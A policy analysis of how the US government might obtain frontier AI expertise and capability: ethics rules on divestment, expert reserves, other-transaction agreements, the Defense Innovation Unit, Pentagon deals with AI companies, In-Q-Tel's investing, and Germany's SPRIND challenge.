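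A particular matter can be a single contract, or a rule aimed at an identifiable group such as the developers of large AI models. The ban does not cover broad policies that affect many different kinds of people and businesses. Regulations also exempt small holdings of publicly traded shares, but a $5 million holding is too large to qualify.

Selling the shares removes the conflict. The Office of Government Ethics can issue a certificate that postpones the capital gains tax if the seller reinvests in Treasury securities or diversified funds, though special government employees cannot get one. The researcher still gives up any later rise in the share price, and a private company may restrict when employees can sell. Employees who leave usually also forfeit unvested shares. OpenAI cannot make up the difference with a salary supplement, because 18 U.S.C. 209 generally bars regular federal employees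 from taking outside pay for their government work.

A researcher who keeps the shares usually has to recuse themselves from every decision that could affect them. This might barely affect the work of a cancer biologist with shares in an AI company, but it would rule out most of the job of directing a government AI program. A director with OpenAI shares would have to stay out of any contract with OpenAI, any rules for AI developers, and probably any competition among OpenAI's rivals, since a large award to one of them could hurt OpenAI. If the program trained its own frontier model, that model might compete with OpenAI's products, and ethics lawyers would have to judge whether each major decision had a direct and predictable effect on the shares.

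The official who appoints the researcher can instead grant a waiver. The researcher must first fully disclose the holding, and the official must find in writing that it is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of the researcher's work. That finding is hard to make about shares worth more than eleven times the highest salary DARPA can pay. A looser test, which weighs the government's need for a person against the conflict of interest, applies only to special government employees on advisory committees.

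Large financial interests have not always prevented a waiver, however. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee, received waivers for both subjects in 2025 after selling many of his holdings. A director who chose which AI companies to pay would have a more immediate conflict than Sacks did as a policy adviser.

Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, lists divestment rules, pay caps and slow hiring among the reasons the government cannot compete with industry, and proposes a special hiring authority for AI experts. Divestment is costly for people whose savings are mostly in one company's shares. But weakening the rules for officials who award very large AI contracts would risk the favoritism the rules exist to prevent. Better tax treatment and more time to sell would lower the cost without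 that risk.

### A reserve of outside experts

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directs agencies to use their special hiring and pay authorities to bring in technical AI staff. It also gives the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) 120 days, until early October, to begin efforts to establish an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of outside experts. The government could call on them as needed for national security problems involving AI, without hiring them permanently. The memorandum does not specify how many people would join, how often they would serve or who would pay them.

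ARI welcomes the idea but points out that Congress has neither funded the reserve nor authorized it in law, so it might not survive a change of administration. ARI wants Congress to charter a reserve whose members get security clearances in advance.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had already proposed something similar. Its report describes seven AI-related crises that could occur within two to five years, including AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and military system failures that escalate a conflict. Days would matter in such a crisis, but hiring typically takes months. The institute examined the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, expert and consultant appointments, and Schedule A, a set of exceptions to competitive hiring. It found all three promising in principle but limited by slow hiring, clearances and conflict-of-interest rules. Its proposed National AI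 Reserve Corps would keep a pool of people with clearances ready to serve. Agencies could also sign contracts in advance and activate them when a crisis began.

Advance clearances would remove one of the worst delays, but they wouldn't resolve conflicts of interest, because a reservist who still works for an AI company has to treat that company's financial interests as their own. In a crisis caused by a company's model, the company's own employees would probably know the model best, but they would be the hardest experts to use.

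An earlier and broader plan stalled in Congress. The Well News' *NSCAI Urges Creation of US Digital Service Academy, Digital Reserve Corps* reports that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise on AI strategy, called for a reserve of civilian technologists in its final report in March 2021. House members introduced a bill that July, but it died in committee, according to LegiScan's *National Digital Reserve Corps Act* (2021). Representatives Tony Gonzales and Robin Kelly tried again in June 2023. The House referred their bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and ProPublica's *National Digital Reserve Corps Act* (2023) lists no later action.

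That bill dealt with practical questions that the 2026 memorandum leaves to OPM. The General Services Administration, which provides offices and technology to other agencies, would have lent out the reservists. The Office of Rep. Robin Kelly said that reservists could obtain and keep security clearances, and that the Labor Department would have to write rules ensuring they could return to their regular jobs after their annual service. Job protection matters for recruiting mid-career people, and a presidential memorandum cannot by itself require private employers to provide it.

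### Mission and influence as a substitute for pay

Some experts take government jobs despite the pay. A DARPA program manager can start a multimillion-dollar program and choose its teams, which few companies or universities would let a newcomer do. A short term also limits how much income they give up, and a professor on loan from a university has a tenured job to return to.

Recruitment figures offer some support. The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people in the year from October 2023, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. The Tech Force, a newer program that brings engineers into agencies for up to two years, had hired about 500 by November 2026 (Robles 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). It especially seeks people early in their careers, who have fewer company shares to give up. Britain's AI Security Institute has hired researchers from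 OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which is better evidence on whether people with frontier experience will join government.

Government work may be losing its appeal even among young people. *OPM's federal hiring push runs up against young workers' waning interest* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a visit to Texas Christian University in November, where OPM's director and the transportation secretary urged students to consider federal careers despite the administration's cuts to the workforce. A promise of public service is less persuasive from an employer that recently dismissed workers. Short tours reduce this problem because someone who plans to leave in two years has less reason to worry about job security.

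The prospect of influence also attracts people less when many others share it. DARPA has 140 special posts, and many of the people in them direct their own programs. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, frontier AI companies employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security alone. An agency that trained its own frontier models would need a comparable staff, and most of them would work under somebody else's direction, writing code, running experiments or maintaining the computers. They could do similar work at a company for several times the pay, probably with more computing power.

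## Buying through flexible agreements: other transactions and the Defense Innovation Unit

An agency that cannot hire the people who train frontier models can try to buy from the companies that employ them. Many technology companies avoid standard government contracts, which come with special accounting rules, fixed terms on inventions and data, and long waits. In 1989 Congress let DARPA avoid most of these problems by using other transactions (OTs). An OT is a legally binding federal agreement that is not a standard procurement contract, grant or cooperative agreement (a grant in which the agency takes part in the work). The whole Defense Department can now use OTs, and it spends about $18 billion a year through them.

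### What an other transaction removes and what it keeps

The Federal Acquisition Regulation does not apply to an other transaction (OT). The two sides can start from a "blank sheet of paper," in the words of GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), and negotiate nearly every term. An OT also frees a company from the government's Cost Accounting Standards, which companies with large standard contracts may have to follow and which govern how they assign costs to government work. A firm that has only sold to businesses might need a second accounting system to comply with those standards.

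An other transaction also frees both sides from the standard intellectual property terms, which usually give the government broad rights to data and inventions it has paid for. A company can use this freedom to keep the rights to everything it develops, but a determined agency could also ask for more than the standard terms give.

Prototype agreements are still subject to some procurement rules. Section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code applies the usual procurement ethics law to them and requires competition "to the maximum extent practicable." An agreement worth more than $5 million must normally let GAO examine the company's records for up to three years after the last payment. But a company is exempt if, in the previous year, it signed no other agreement giving a government body audit access, which makes the newcomers that OTs are meant to attract the hardest to audit.

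### Research, prototypes and production

The Defense Department signs three types of other transaction. Research agreements, under 10 U.S.C. 4021, pay for basic, applied or advanced research, often on technology with both commercial and military uses. Prototype agreements pay a company to build or adapt something and show that it works. Follow-on production agreements pay for wider use of a successful prototype, and the department can award them without a new competition if it chose the prototype participants competitively and they completed the prototype.

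The legal definition of a prototype is broad. It includes a proof of concept, a business process, and a new application of commercial technology for defense, so adapting an existing language model for military planners would qualify.

A prototype project must also meet one of four conditions:

- at least one nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution takes a significant part;
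- all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional defense contractors;
- sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost;
- the agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

A nontraditional defense contractor is, roughly, one that has had no defense contract subject to the full Cost Accounting Standards in the past year. Large companies can qualify, and GAO classes Microsoft as nontraditional. Frontier AI companies should have little trouble meeting the first condition.

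Larger agreements need higher approval.

| Agreement and expected cost | Who must approve it in writing | Required finding | Notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, up to $100 million | Nobody beyond the usual contracting staff | None beyond the four conditions | None |
| Prototype, over $100 million and up to $500 million | Head of the contracting office, or the director of DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit or the Missile Defense Agency | Using an OT is essential to the project's success | None |
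| Prototype, over $500 million | Senior procurement executive, or one of the same three directors | Using an OT is essential to critical national security objectives | 30 days in advance |
| Follow-on production, over $100 million | A senior acquisition or research official, or one of the same three directors | Using an OT is essential to critical national security objectives | At the time of the award |

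The law sets no maximum value for a prototype agreement. If Congress had provided the money, DARPA's director could sign a billion-dollar agreement after making a written finding and waiting 30 days. A small agency that wanted to fund a very large AI project would be limited by its budget rather than its legal authority.

The authority is narrower when a department only wants to buy a finished commercial product. An order from the defense secretary in March 2025 made OTs the default for much military software, and a presidential order in April 2025 gave them a general preference, but the law still ties them to research and prototypes (Kwastel and Murphy 2026, *Expanding Other Transaction Authority*). Kwastel and Murphy, who work at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for federal agencies, want Congress to allow competitive OTs for purely commercial purchases, as it already does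 for NASA, the Commerce Department and several other agencies. The change would end the need for some legal workarounds. It would also turn an exemption meant for experiments into a second procurement system with few written rules, so it deserves more scrutiny than a technical correction would.

### From a posted problem to a signed agreement

In 2016 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, combined prototype OTs with a new kind of competition called a commercial solutions opening (CSO). In a CSO, the unit and a military customer describe what they need in a few paragraphs, without specifying the technology. Companies propose existing commercial technology in a brief of a few pages or slides. The unit invites the most promising companies to present their ideas, asks one or more for a full proposal, and negotiates the work, price and rights with them.

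The unit's target for the whole process has been 60 to 90 days. That is much shorter than the 255-day median for large defense contracts but longer than the 29-day median for smaller ones, although a CSO often brings in a company that has never worked for the military. In a closer comparison, officials from a Space Force program told GAO that using a prototype OT with oral presentations cut two to three months from a selection they had expected to take five months.

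One early CSO left an unusually full public record because it ended in a legal dispute. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, wanted to shift its software to the commercial cloud. The Defense Innovation Unit ran the competition, and in May 2017 REAN Cloud, a small Virginia company, received a prototype agreement worth a few million dollars. In February 2018 an Army contracting office gave REAN a follow-on production agreement, without a new competition, worth up to $950 million and open to the whole Defense Department. On paper, REAN had gone from prototype to production in about the time the department takes to sign a typical large contract.

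Oracle, a much bigger software company, protested to GAO that month. In March the department cut the ceiling to $65 million and limited the work to Transportation Command, but Oracle did not withdraw its protest.

GAO does not normally review the award of an OT, because an OT is not a procurement contract, but it does consider whether an agency had the legal right to use one. The Army argued that Oracle had no standing because it had never competed for the prototype. GAO replied that the original call had not mentioned a follow-on agreement, so Oracle could not have known how much was at stake. GAO upheld the protest in *Oracle America, Inc.* on May 31, 2018, for two reasons. The law at the time required the prototype agreement itself to provide for follow-on production, and REAN's did not. The prototype was also incomplete, because REAN had not finished work that the Army had added to it.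 GAO recommended ending the production agreement, and the department did so.

Congress has since made the first mistake harder to repeat. A 2022 amendment allows a noncompetitive follow-on even if the original call did not mention one, and a 2024 amendment lets an agency make the follow-on as a separate award. The participants must still complete the prototype successfully. Oracle's underlying complaint therefore carries less legal weight today, but it was reasonable, because companies decide whether to compete when the job looks small, and the winner may later receive a job hundreds of times larger without competition.

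The Court of Federal Claims has since pointed to another weakness. In *Telesto Group v. United States*, a dispute over an Army business system, the court observed in a footnote that the department's own regulations still limit prototype OTs to weapons, although the law does not. Telesto had not raised the point, so the court did not rule on it. Kwastel and Murphy, who describe the case, want the department to repeal those regulations before another company raises the point.

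### Eighteen billion dollars, poorly tracked

Federal agencies spent $18.4 billion through other transactions in fiscal year 2024, $2.2 billion more than the year before, according to GAO's *Governmentwide Contracting* (2025). Official totals for federal contracts exclude this money. For fiscal year 2025, *Other Transactions*, by GovSpend, a company that sells procurement data, reports $18.3 billion, including $17.9 billion by the Defense Department. DARPA's spending through these agreements grew from $347 million in 2021 to $1.2 billion in 2025, more than a quarter of its budget.

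The 2025 orders to prefer OTs had little visible effect at first. GovWin IQ's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* counts 2,069 new awards and changes to existing ones in the spring quarter of 2025, compared with 1,979 in the same quarter of 2024. Two quarters are too few to judge the orders, but these figures don't show a rush away from ordinary contracts.

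GAO found that from fiscal year 2021 to 2024, ten recipients took 57 percent of the Defense Department's OT money. Four were traditional contractors, such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. Another four manage consortia, which are groups of companies, universities and nonprofits that the department can approach together with a problem. The largest, Advanced Technology International, received $15.5 billion and passed most of it on to members.

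The department often cannot tell where the money goes after that. About 94 percent of OT spending went to agreements reported as having significant participation by a nontraditional contractor, but one small subcontractor can be enough to qualify. The department does not know how much of this $59 billion nontraditional contractors received, although attracting them is one of the main reasons for using OTs. In 395 of the 2,431 consortium records that GAO checked for 2023 and 2024, officials had named the managing organization instead of the member that did the work.

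Results are also hard to trace, although Congress wants to know how often prototypes lead to production. For fiscal year 2023 the department reported that prototype OTs had led to 48 standard production contracts, but GAO found that only seven were standard production contracts and most of the others were OTs. Officials attributed the error to a field they had accidentally left out of the data request. The department agreed to build a proper tracking system, but until it works, nobody can say whether $56 billion of prototype agreements over four years produced more usable equipment than ordinary contracts would have.

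GAO also examined 18 weapons programs that began with OTs. Ten had switched or planned to switch to standard contracts before production, two planned to use the noncompetitive follow-on, two would deliver entirely through prototype agreements, and four had no settled plan. Officials valued the flexibility of OTs early on, but many preferred standard contracts for production because they give the government more information about a contractor's costs. GAO's sample was not representative, but these officials had used both systems, and most chose standard contracts for production, the most expensive stage.

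OTs have not prevented expensive disappointments either. The Army gave Microsoft a production OT worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, then scaled the program back after hardware and software problems. By April 2025, the Army had committed about $1.4 billion and planned a new competition. Officials told GAO that even a well-written agreement cannot make up for poor planning.

Favoritism is a more serious danger, because the exemption gives officials discretion. Davis and Faturechi (2026), in *The Pentagon awarded $350M to a firm tied to a senior DOD official*, report that the department arranged a $281 million consulting deal as an OT without competitive bids. The deal's size and the use of an OT for consulting shocked experts. One deal does not show a pattern, but single-source OT awards totaled $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2025, about a tenth of all OT awards by value,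 according to GovSpend. Weak records make it hard to tell which were justified.

### The Defense Innovation Unit's changing independence

The Defense Innovation Unit's independence has depended on who its director answers to and who controls its money and staff. Defense Secretary Ash Carter founded it in Silicon Valley in 2015 as the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental. It had little money and no quick way to sign agreements, so it could introduce start-ups to the military but had to persuade others to buy from them. In May 2016 Carter restarted it with new leaders and had it report directly to him, and the first commercial solutions opening (CSO) followed within weeks. Reporting to the secretary gave the unit independence, but only as long as the secretary took a personal interest in it.

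After Carter left, the department put the unit under the undersecretary for research and engineering, who also oversees DARPA. In 2018 it dropped "Experimental" from the unit's name. The unit became a more permanent part of the department but no longer reported directly to the secretary. Secretary Lloyd Austin restored direct reporting in April 2023 and brought in Doug Beck, a former Apple executive, as director. That December, Congress passed a law requiring the director to report to the secretary "without intervening authority," so no later secretary can legally end the arrangement on their own. The unit's budget also grew to about $1 billion a year.

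Beck resigned on August 25, 2025. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, took over as acting head, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *CTO to Lead Defense Innovation Unit* (2025). Under the law, which had not changed, the undersecretary was supposed to have no authority between the unit and the secretary, but Michael ran the unit himself for the next several months. An official reorganization giving him that control would have needed Congress's approval.

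On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reorganized the department's technology offices in a memorandum, *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (Department of War, 2026). He made Michael chief technology officer over six organizations, including DARPA and the Defense Innovation Unit, and told him to review each one's strategy and projects every year. Hegseth also made the unit a field activity, the department's term for an organization that provides a service to several branches of the military. Five days later, the Defense Innovation Unit (2026) announced that Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs partner, would be its director.

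The new status had mixed effects on the unit's independence. Previously, the unit's money came through the budget of the secretary's office, and a separate headquarters service managed its staff. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 10 U.S.C. § 191 and Section 8044* (2026), a Justice Department opinion on whether the change was legal, states that field-activity directors have more control over their budgets and personnel. But the law on field activities requires a supervisor below the secretary, and Hegseth chose Michael. The opinion concludes that this arrangement is compatible with the 2023 law because the secretary and Michael can both supervise the unit, as long as the director keeps a direct line to the secretary.

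Michael supervises the unit's strategy, planning and budgeting, so it has less freedom to set its own priorities. The memorandum promises it "operational independence," which probably means it can still choose companies and sign agreements without asking him. The unit's director also keeps the legal power to approve even the largest prototype agreements.

West says the new status gave the unit permanence, though the 2023 law had already done most of that. In July 2026 he used his control over its organization to cut seven technology portfolios to three. The old ones were AI, autonomy, cyber, energy, human systems, space and emerging technology. According to DefenseScoop's *DIU aims to reduce the military’s ‘cost per kill’*, the new ones are:

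- drones and autonomous warfare;
- "kill webs," which link satellites, sensors, networks and command systems;
- "10x" technologies, which promise very large gains in price, speed or capability.

AI no longer has a separate portfolio, and West expects every team to use it. The cut did not change the unit's legal position, but it tied the unit's work more closely to Hegseth's priorities, above all cheap drones in large numbers. West has promised to publish scorecards on what the unit delivers. The unit can still buy AI. The Cipher Brief (2026) reports that it made a $99 million prototype award for AI software that combines the department's purchasing and budget data. But with only a billion-dollar budget and an urgent demand for drones, the unit is a poor candidate to lead a national AI project.

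### Frontier AI under agreement

The Pentagon's largest agreements with frontier AI companies came from another office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. In June 2025 it signed a prototype OT with OpenAI, and in July it announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million. The companies were to develop prototypes that used their most advanced models for military operations and office work.

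A ceiling is the most the department can spend, and it can commit far less. It committed just under $2 million when it signed with OpenAI. The ceiling still affects who must approve an agreement. A $200 million prototype needs a senior contracting official's written finding, but not the 30 days' notice to Congress required at $500 million. The four agreements together could reach $800 million without requiring that notice, because the law applies the limits to each agreement separately.

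In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence," and the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's programs and partnerships are continuing and that the new name reflects no technical milestone. The only officials now listed on the office's website are its head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy. In November, spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven, the military's main AI system for battlefield information, which Palantir built. Outsiders, who already struggle to follow OTs through official records, now also have trouble finding out who manages some of the systems these offices are responsible for.

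A dispute with Anthropic tested how much control such an agreement provides. Anthropic let the military use its Claude models, including on classified networks, but its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would restrict defense contractors' use of its products, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, with up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. That night, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its own models on classified networks.

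Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation.

The department's supporters argue that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses its tools. Anthropic's supporters reply that a company can refuse to sell its work for uses it considers dangerous, especially when it doubts that the technology is reliable enough. Whoever is right, the agreement did not give the department the power to settle the question. The department resorted to threats because Anthropic controlled the model. It could also stop buying from Anthropic and turn to a competitor, which is considerable power for a customer, but that would not change how any company trains its models.

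Under the 2025 agreements, the department buys access to models and assistance in adapting them to military work. This can be very useful, since a command can get a secure version of a commercial model, engineers to connect it to military data, and tests on its own tasks. Nothing the department or the companies announced gave the government ownership of a model, a say in how the companies train the next one, or control of their computers and researchers. The agreements also do not directly fund frontier development, because the companies trained these models for a much larger commercial market.

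An agency could use an OT to buy more than this. It could pay for a training run and negotiate for a copy of the finished model, the right to modify it, or a guarantee that the service will continue if the two sides have a dispute. Companies would probably demand a very high price for a copy of their most valuable product, and $200 million gives the department little bargaining power. The agency would also have to know what to ask for. A standard contract contains clauses that protect the government even if its negotiators overlook something, but an OT contains only the protections that the government's own staff think to write in.

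## Investing in companies: In-Q-Tel and Germany's SPRIND

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements made it a customer of the frontier AI companies. A government can also buy shares in technology companies while they are young and cheap, as the CIA has done since 1999 through In-Q-Tel. Germany's SPRIND has a bolder plan to pay ten small teams to grow into frontier laboratories without taking shares in them.

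### How In-Q-Tel works

In 1998 a group of CIA officials looked for a faster way to get commercial technology into the agency. According to *The CIA's In-Q-Tel Model* (Molzahn, 2003), they considered and rejected several kinds of government office, mainly because they doubted that any could keep up with the computer industry. They settled on a private nonprofit corporation, In-Q-Tel. Smith (2014), a lawyer who helped design it, compares it to the investment groups inside Intel, Motorola and Disney. Because it is private, In-Q-Tel can hire, pay and sign deals as a company would, but a five-year charter and an annual contract tie it to the government.

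Secrecy makes it hard for an intelligence agency to tell start-ups what it needs. In In-Q-Tel's early years, a 13-person team inside the CIA, the In-Q-Tel Interface Center, asked the agency's offices about their technical problems. It ranked the answers, removed the classified details and gave In-Q-Tel a "problem set" for the year. The 2001 list included secure mobile offices and tools for finding information on the web. In-Q-Tel searched for companies that might help, invested in some, and tested their products against the problem. The interface center then brought promising products into the CIA for a trial, which normally lasted 12 to 18 months. If the trial went well, the CIA bought the product under a separate contract, though In-Q-Tel could not require it to.

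In-Q-Tel typically buys a small stake in a company and also pays it to adapt its product for government users. It currently spends $250,000 to $500,000 on shares and up to $5 million on the adaptation work, according to *Public-private Partnership Mission Investing In Medical Technology* by Rubinson (2026), an In-Q-Tel vice president. In-Q-Tel invests alongside private venture capital firms and never takes control. It may get information about the company's affairs and have a non-voting observer at board meetings.

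These limits have changed little since 2002, when Molzahn reported a $5 million ceiling on In-Q-Tel's total commitment to one company. Slides by In-Q-Tel (2024) gave $3 million for a deal with both parts. Actual payments are often smaller. The largest payment for technology development listed in In-Q-Tel's latest tax filing, for the year to March 2025, was $1.34 million, according to Siviq's *In Q Tel Inc*.

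In-Q-Tel received $114 million in contributions and grants that year, and investment income helped bring its revenue to $132 million. ProPublica's *In Q Tel Inc*, which collects the earlier filings, shows contributions between $93 million and $124 million every year since 2018. In-Q-Tel uses this money to support a staff of about 200 and make some 80 investments a year.

Federal pay limits don't apply to In-Q-Tel. Its chief executive, Steve Bowsher, received $3.96 million according to its latest filing, about nine times the most that DARPA can pay anyone. Critics have complained about such sums at a publicly funded nonprofit. Sue Gordon, the former CIA officer who led the effort to set up In-Q-Tel, told German (2025), in *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril*, that the head of a large defense contractor makes far more. That is true, but a frontier AI company would be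 a better comparison, and In-Q-Tel's pay shows that a publicly funded body can get much closer to what those companies pay if it is legally private.

### Keyhole and other deals

In 2003 In-Q-Tel invested in Keyhole, a small company that made mapping software. The customer was the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, the Pentagon office that then handled satellite pictures and maps. In-Q-Tel says the agency used the software to support American troops in Iraq within weeks. Google later bought Keyhole and in 2005 released a commercial version of the software as Google Earth.

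The government got what it wanted, a useful product quickly and at low cost, but no lasting say in the technology. Once Google owned Keyhole, Google decided what to build next and who could use it. This hardly mattered for mapping software, because the agency could keep buying the software.

Altaeros, one of In-Q-Tel's less famous investments, built an unmanned blimp that carried a communications antenna. The blimp tore apart in the air during a demonstration for a government agency. The agency's staff suggested that Altaeros buy stronger fabric from one of the military's suppliers, and the next version worked. A private investor could have paid for a second blimp, but probably could not have introduced the engineers to a secret customer who knew which fabric to use.

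In-Q-Tel measures its success by trials and adoptions more than by profit. In Aerospace America's *Not-for-Profit Serves as Strategic Investor to Bridge Government Capability Gaps*, Jenny Irvine, a vice president at In-Q-Tel, says government users try out about 70 percent of the technologies and adopt about 50 percent. These would be excellent results for young companies, but they are In-Q-Tel's own numbers, and an adoption could mean anything from one office to a whole agency. Outsiders can check little, because many of the customers are secret and In-Q-Tel does not publish its financial statements or its conflict-of-interest policy.

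The figure for private money needs even more caution. In-Q-Tel has said that private investors put in about $40 for each dollar it invests, up from about $15 in 2016. It argues that this spares taxpayers much of the cost of development. But the ratio can include money that private firms would have invested anyway. If In-Q-Tel puts $500,000 into a financing round in which private firms invest $20 million, the ratio is 40 to 1 whether or not In-Q-Tel influenced those firms. Paul Kwan of General Catalyst, a large venture firm, told German that In-Q-Tel's technical vetting is a valuable "stamp of approval." In-Q-Tel probably attracts some extra money, but the ratio doesn't show how much.

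### What the 2001 review found

Congress ordered an outside review of In-Q-Tel when it was barely two years old. The CIA chose Business Executives for National Security to conduct it, and thirty of the group's members did the work. Many came from venture capital firms and investment banks, as Government Executive's *CIA startup technology firm gets cautious thumbs-up* (2001) reports. In-Q-Tel had received about $81 million by then.

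Several of the reviewers at first had doubts about the legal and competitive effects of a CIA investment firm, but they concluded that the model "makes sense" and that the firm's progress was impressive for its age, according to Nextgov's *CIA's In-Q-Tel still proving its worth* (2001). It was too early to say much about results, so they were mostly judging the design.

They mainly criticized the CIA, which had not told In-Q-Tel clearly what it needed and had no clear plans for using the products that came back, according to Route Fifty's *Give In-Q-Tel more time, review panel says* (2001). Molzahn adds that up to six review boards had to approve new software or hardware before it could go into CIA systems. An outside investor could find a product in weeks, but the product still had to go through the agency's bureaucracy.

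The CIA responded sensibly by setting up a fund to pay for trials, so offices could test products without using their own budgets. Seven trials were running by early 2002. The reviewers also advised In-Q-Tel not to serve other agencies until it had succeeded at the CIA, but it did not wait long. Rubinson lists the mapping agency as a partner from 2001, followed by the FBI, the Defense Intelligence Agency and many others. The Department of Energy joined in 2026.

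*Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters* (2026) describes a partnership between the Pentagon's technology office, the CIA and In-Q-Tel, which the office announced in October. In-Q-Tel will look for companies in six fields, including applied AI, and check their technology. The Pentagon will find military offices willing to sponsor the products. The measure of success is whether prototypes reach field tests with combat commands within 12 months. This at least sets a deadline for the government's half of the job, which the reviewers had found weak 25 years earlier.

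### Trustees with a stake in the companies

In 2016 the *Wall Street Journal* found that nearly half of In-Q-Tel's trustees, who form its board, had some financial connection to a company In-Q-Tel had funded. The *Journal* counted at least 17 investments in companies with such links, and in three cases a trustee also sat on the company's board. Climateer Investing's *The CIA’s Venture-Capital Firm, Like Its Sponsor, Operates in the Shadows* (2016) reproduces much of the article.

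One of those companies was Forterra, a virtual-reality start-up that needed money. Charles Boyd, a retired Air Force general, joined the boards of both Forterra and In-Q-Tel in 2006. He recommended that In-Q-Tel invest, which it did the following year, but he took no part in the decision. Forterra won some government contracts but failed to attract commercial customers and closed in 2010, so In-Q-Tel and the other investors lost heavily. Boyd's stock options paid nothing, and he says he received only $5,000 from the company, as it was closing.

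In-Q-Tel replied that it needs trustees with industry connections to find good technology, and that some trustees are so involved in the industry that In-Q-Tel could hardly avoid every apparent conflict of interest. Trustees could recommend companies they had ties to if they disclosed those ties to In-Q-Tel and the CIA and stayed out of the review and the vote. A CIA spokesman said these safeguards had worked well.

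The defense has some merit, because a board of people who know nobody in Silicon Valley would be little use to a venture investor. But for a start-up competing with hundreds of others for attention, the recommendation may be the most valuable step. If Boyd had been a federal employee, the criminal conflict-of-interest law would have barred him from making the recommendation without a waiver, because he sat on Forterra's board. In-Q-Tel's private status removes that protection along with the government's slow hiring and pay caps.

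The rules today are similar. A trustee with a conflict must withdraw from In-Q-Tel's discussions and votes unless a majority of the disinterested trustees grants a waiver. The latest tax filing reports a $593,748 transaction involving one trustee, Ted Schlein. Tax law requires such disclosures, and the entry is not evidence of wrongdoing. These rules may be tolerable for an investor that writes checks of half a million dollars, but they would be much too weak for a body that gave billions to a handful of AI companies, since nearly everyone qualified to sit on its board would have a financial interest in one of them.

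### How much a stake can influence

In-Q-Tel was an early backer of Palantir, the data-analysis company whose market value had reached about $250 billion by July 2025. That investment gives In-Q-Tel almost no power over Palantir today.

Suppose In-Q-Tel pays $500,000 for 2.5 percent of a start-up worth $20 million. The company later raises money five times, and each time the new investors receive a fifth of the enlarged company. In-Q-Tel's share shrinks to 2.5 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.8 percent. If the company grows to $250 billion, the holding is worth around $2 billion but carries less than 1 percent of the votes. Buying another 1 percent at that point would cost $2.5 billion, or about 19 years of In-Q-Tel's revenue.

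In-Q-Tel has the most influence when a company is new, has ten employees and badly wants a government customer. At that stage it can pay for a particular feature or persuade the engineers to change a design. In May, Bowsher told Axios (*In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage*, 2026) that In-Q-Tel will now make fewer, larger investments in fields such as autonomy and critical infrastructure. Those investments would have to be hundreds of times larger to matter to a frontier AI company.

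Since June 2026, public discussion has turned to far larger federal stakes in AI companies. The government's existing shareholdings give some idea of what these might achieve. In August 2025 the government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised as subsidies. It got no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. In-Q-Tel can get more access to a start-up's boardroom by investing half a million dollars.

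When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the American government received a single "golden share," which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. The share cost almost nothing, but it gives the government more control over those decisions than its 10 percent stake in Intel gives it over any of Intel's.

The effect of a federal stake in an AI company would therefore depend on the rights attached to it. Ordinary shares would give the public part of the profits, which is a reasonable aim if AI makes a few companies extremely rich. But they would not let the government choose what the company trains or obtain a copy of the model unless the agreement granted those rights separately.

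Buying a stake in a large company is expensive and creates a conflict of interest. At market prices, 10 percent of a $250 billion company would cost $25 billion, nearly six times DARPA's annual budget. The government might pay with something other than cash, such as subsidies it has already promised. Either way, it would own part of a company while buying its products and writing the rules for it and its competitors. Because the government would profit when the company's shares rose, it would have a reason to regulate the company leniently.

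### SPRIND's attempt to found frontier laboratories

SPRIND is trying to create frontier AI companies in Europe, which has almost none. Its Next Frontier AI Challenge is its largest competition ever, with €125 million over two years. SPRIND wants at least three European laboratories that develop their own models and can compete with American and Chinese companies.

Teams from more than 30 countries applied. An international jury of researchers, founders and investors heard their pitches in June, and SPRIND (2026) announced the ten winners on July 17. Three are from Germany, two each are from Britain, France and Switzerland, and one is from Italy. Some of the winning teams' founders used to work at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. After each stage, the jury will review the teams' progress and eliminate some of them.

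| Stage | Teams | Money for each team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, to February 2027 | 10 | Up to €3 million | €30 million |
| Second | Up to 6 | Up to €8 million | €48 million |
| Third, to autumn 2028 | Up to 3 | Up to €15.5 million | €46.5 million |

A team that lasts to the end can receive €26.5 million. SPRIND then plans to help each of the three winners raise up to €1 billion from public and private investors. It has not promised that money, and no investor has to provide it.

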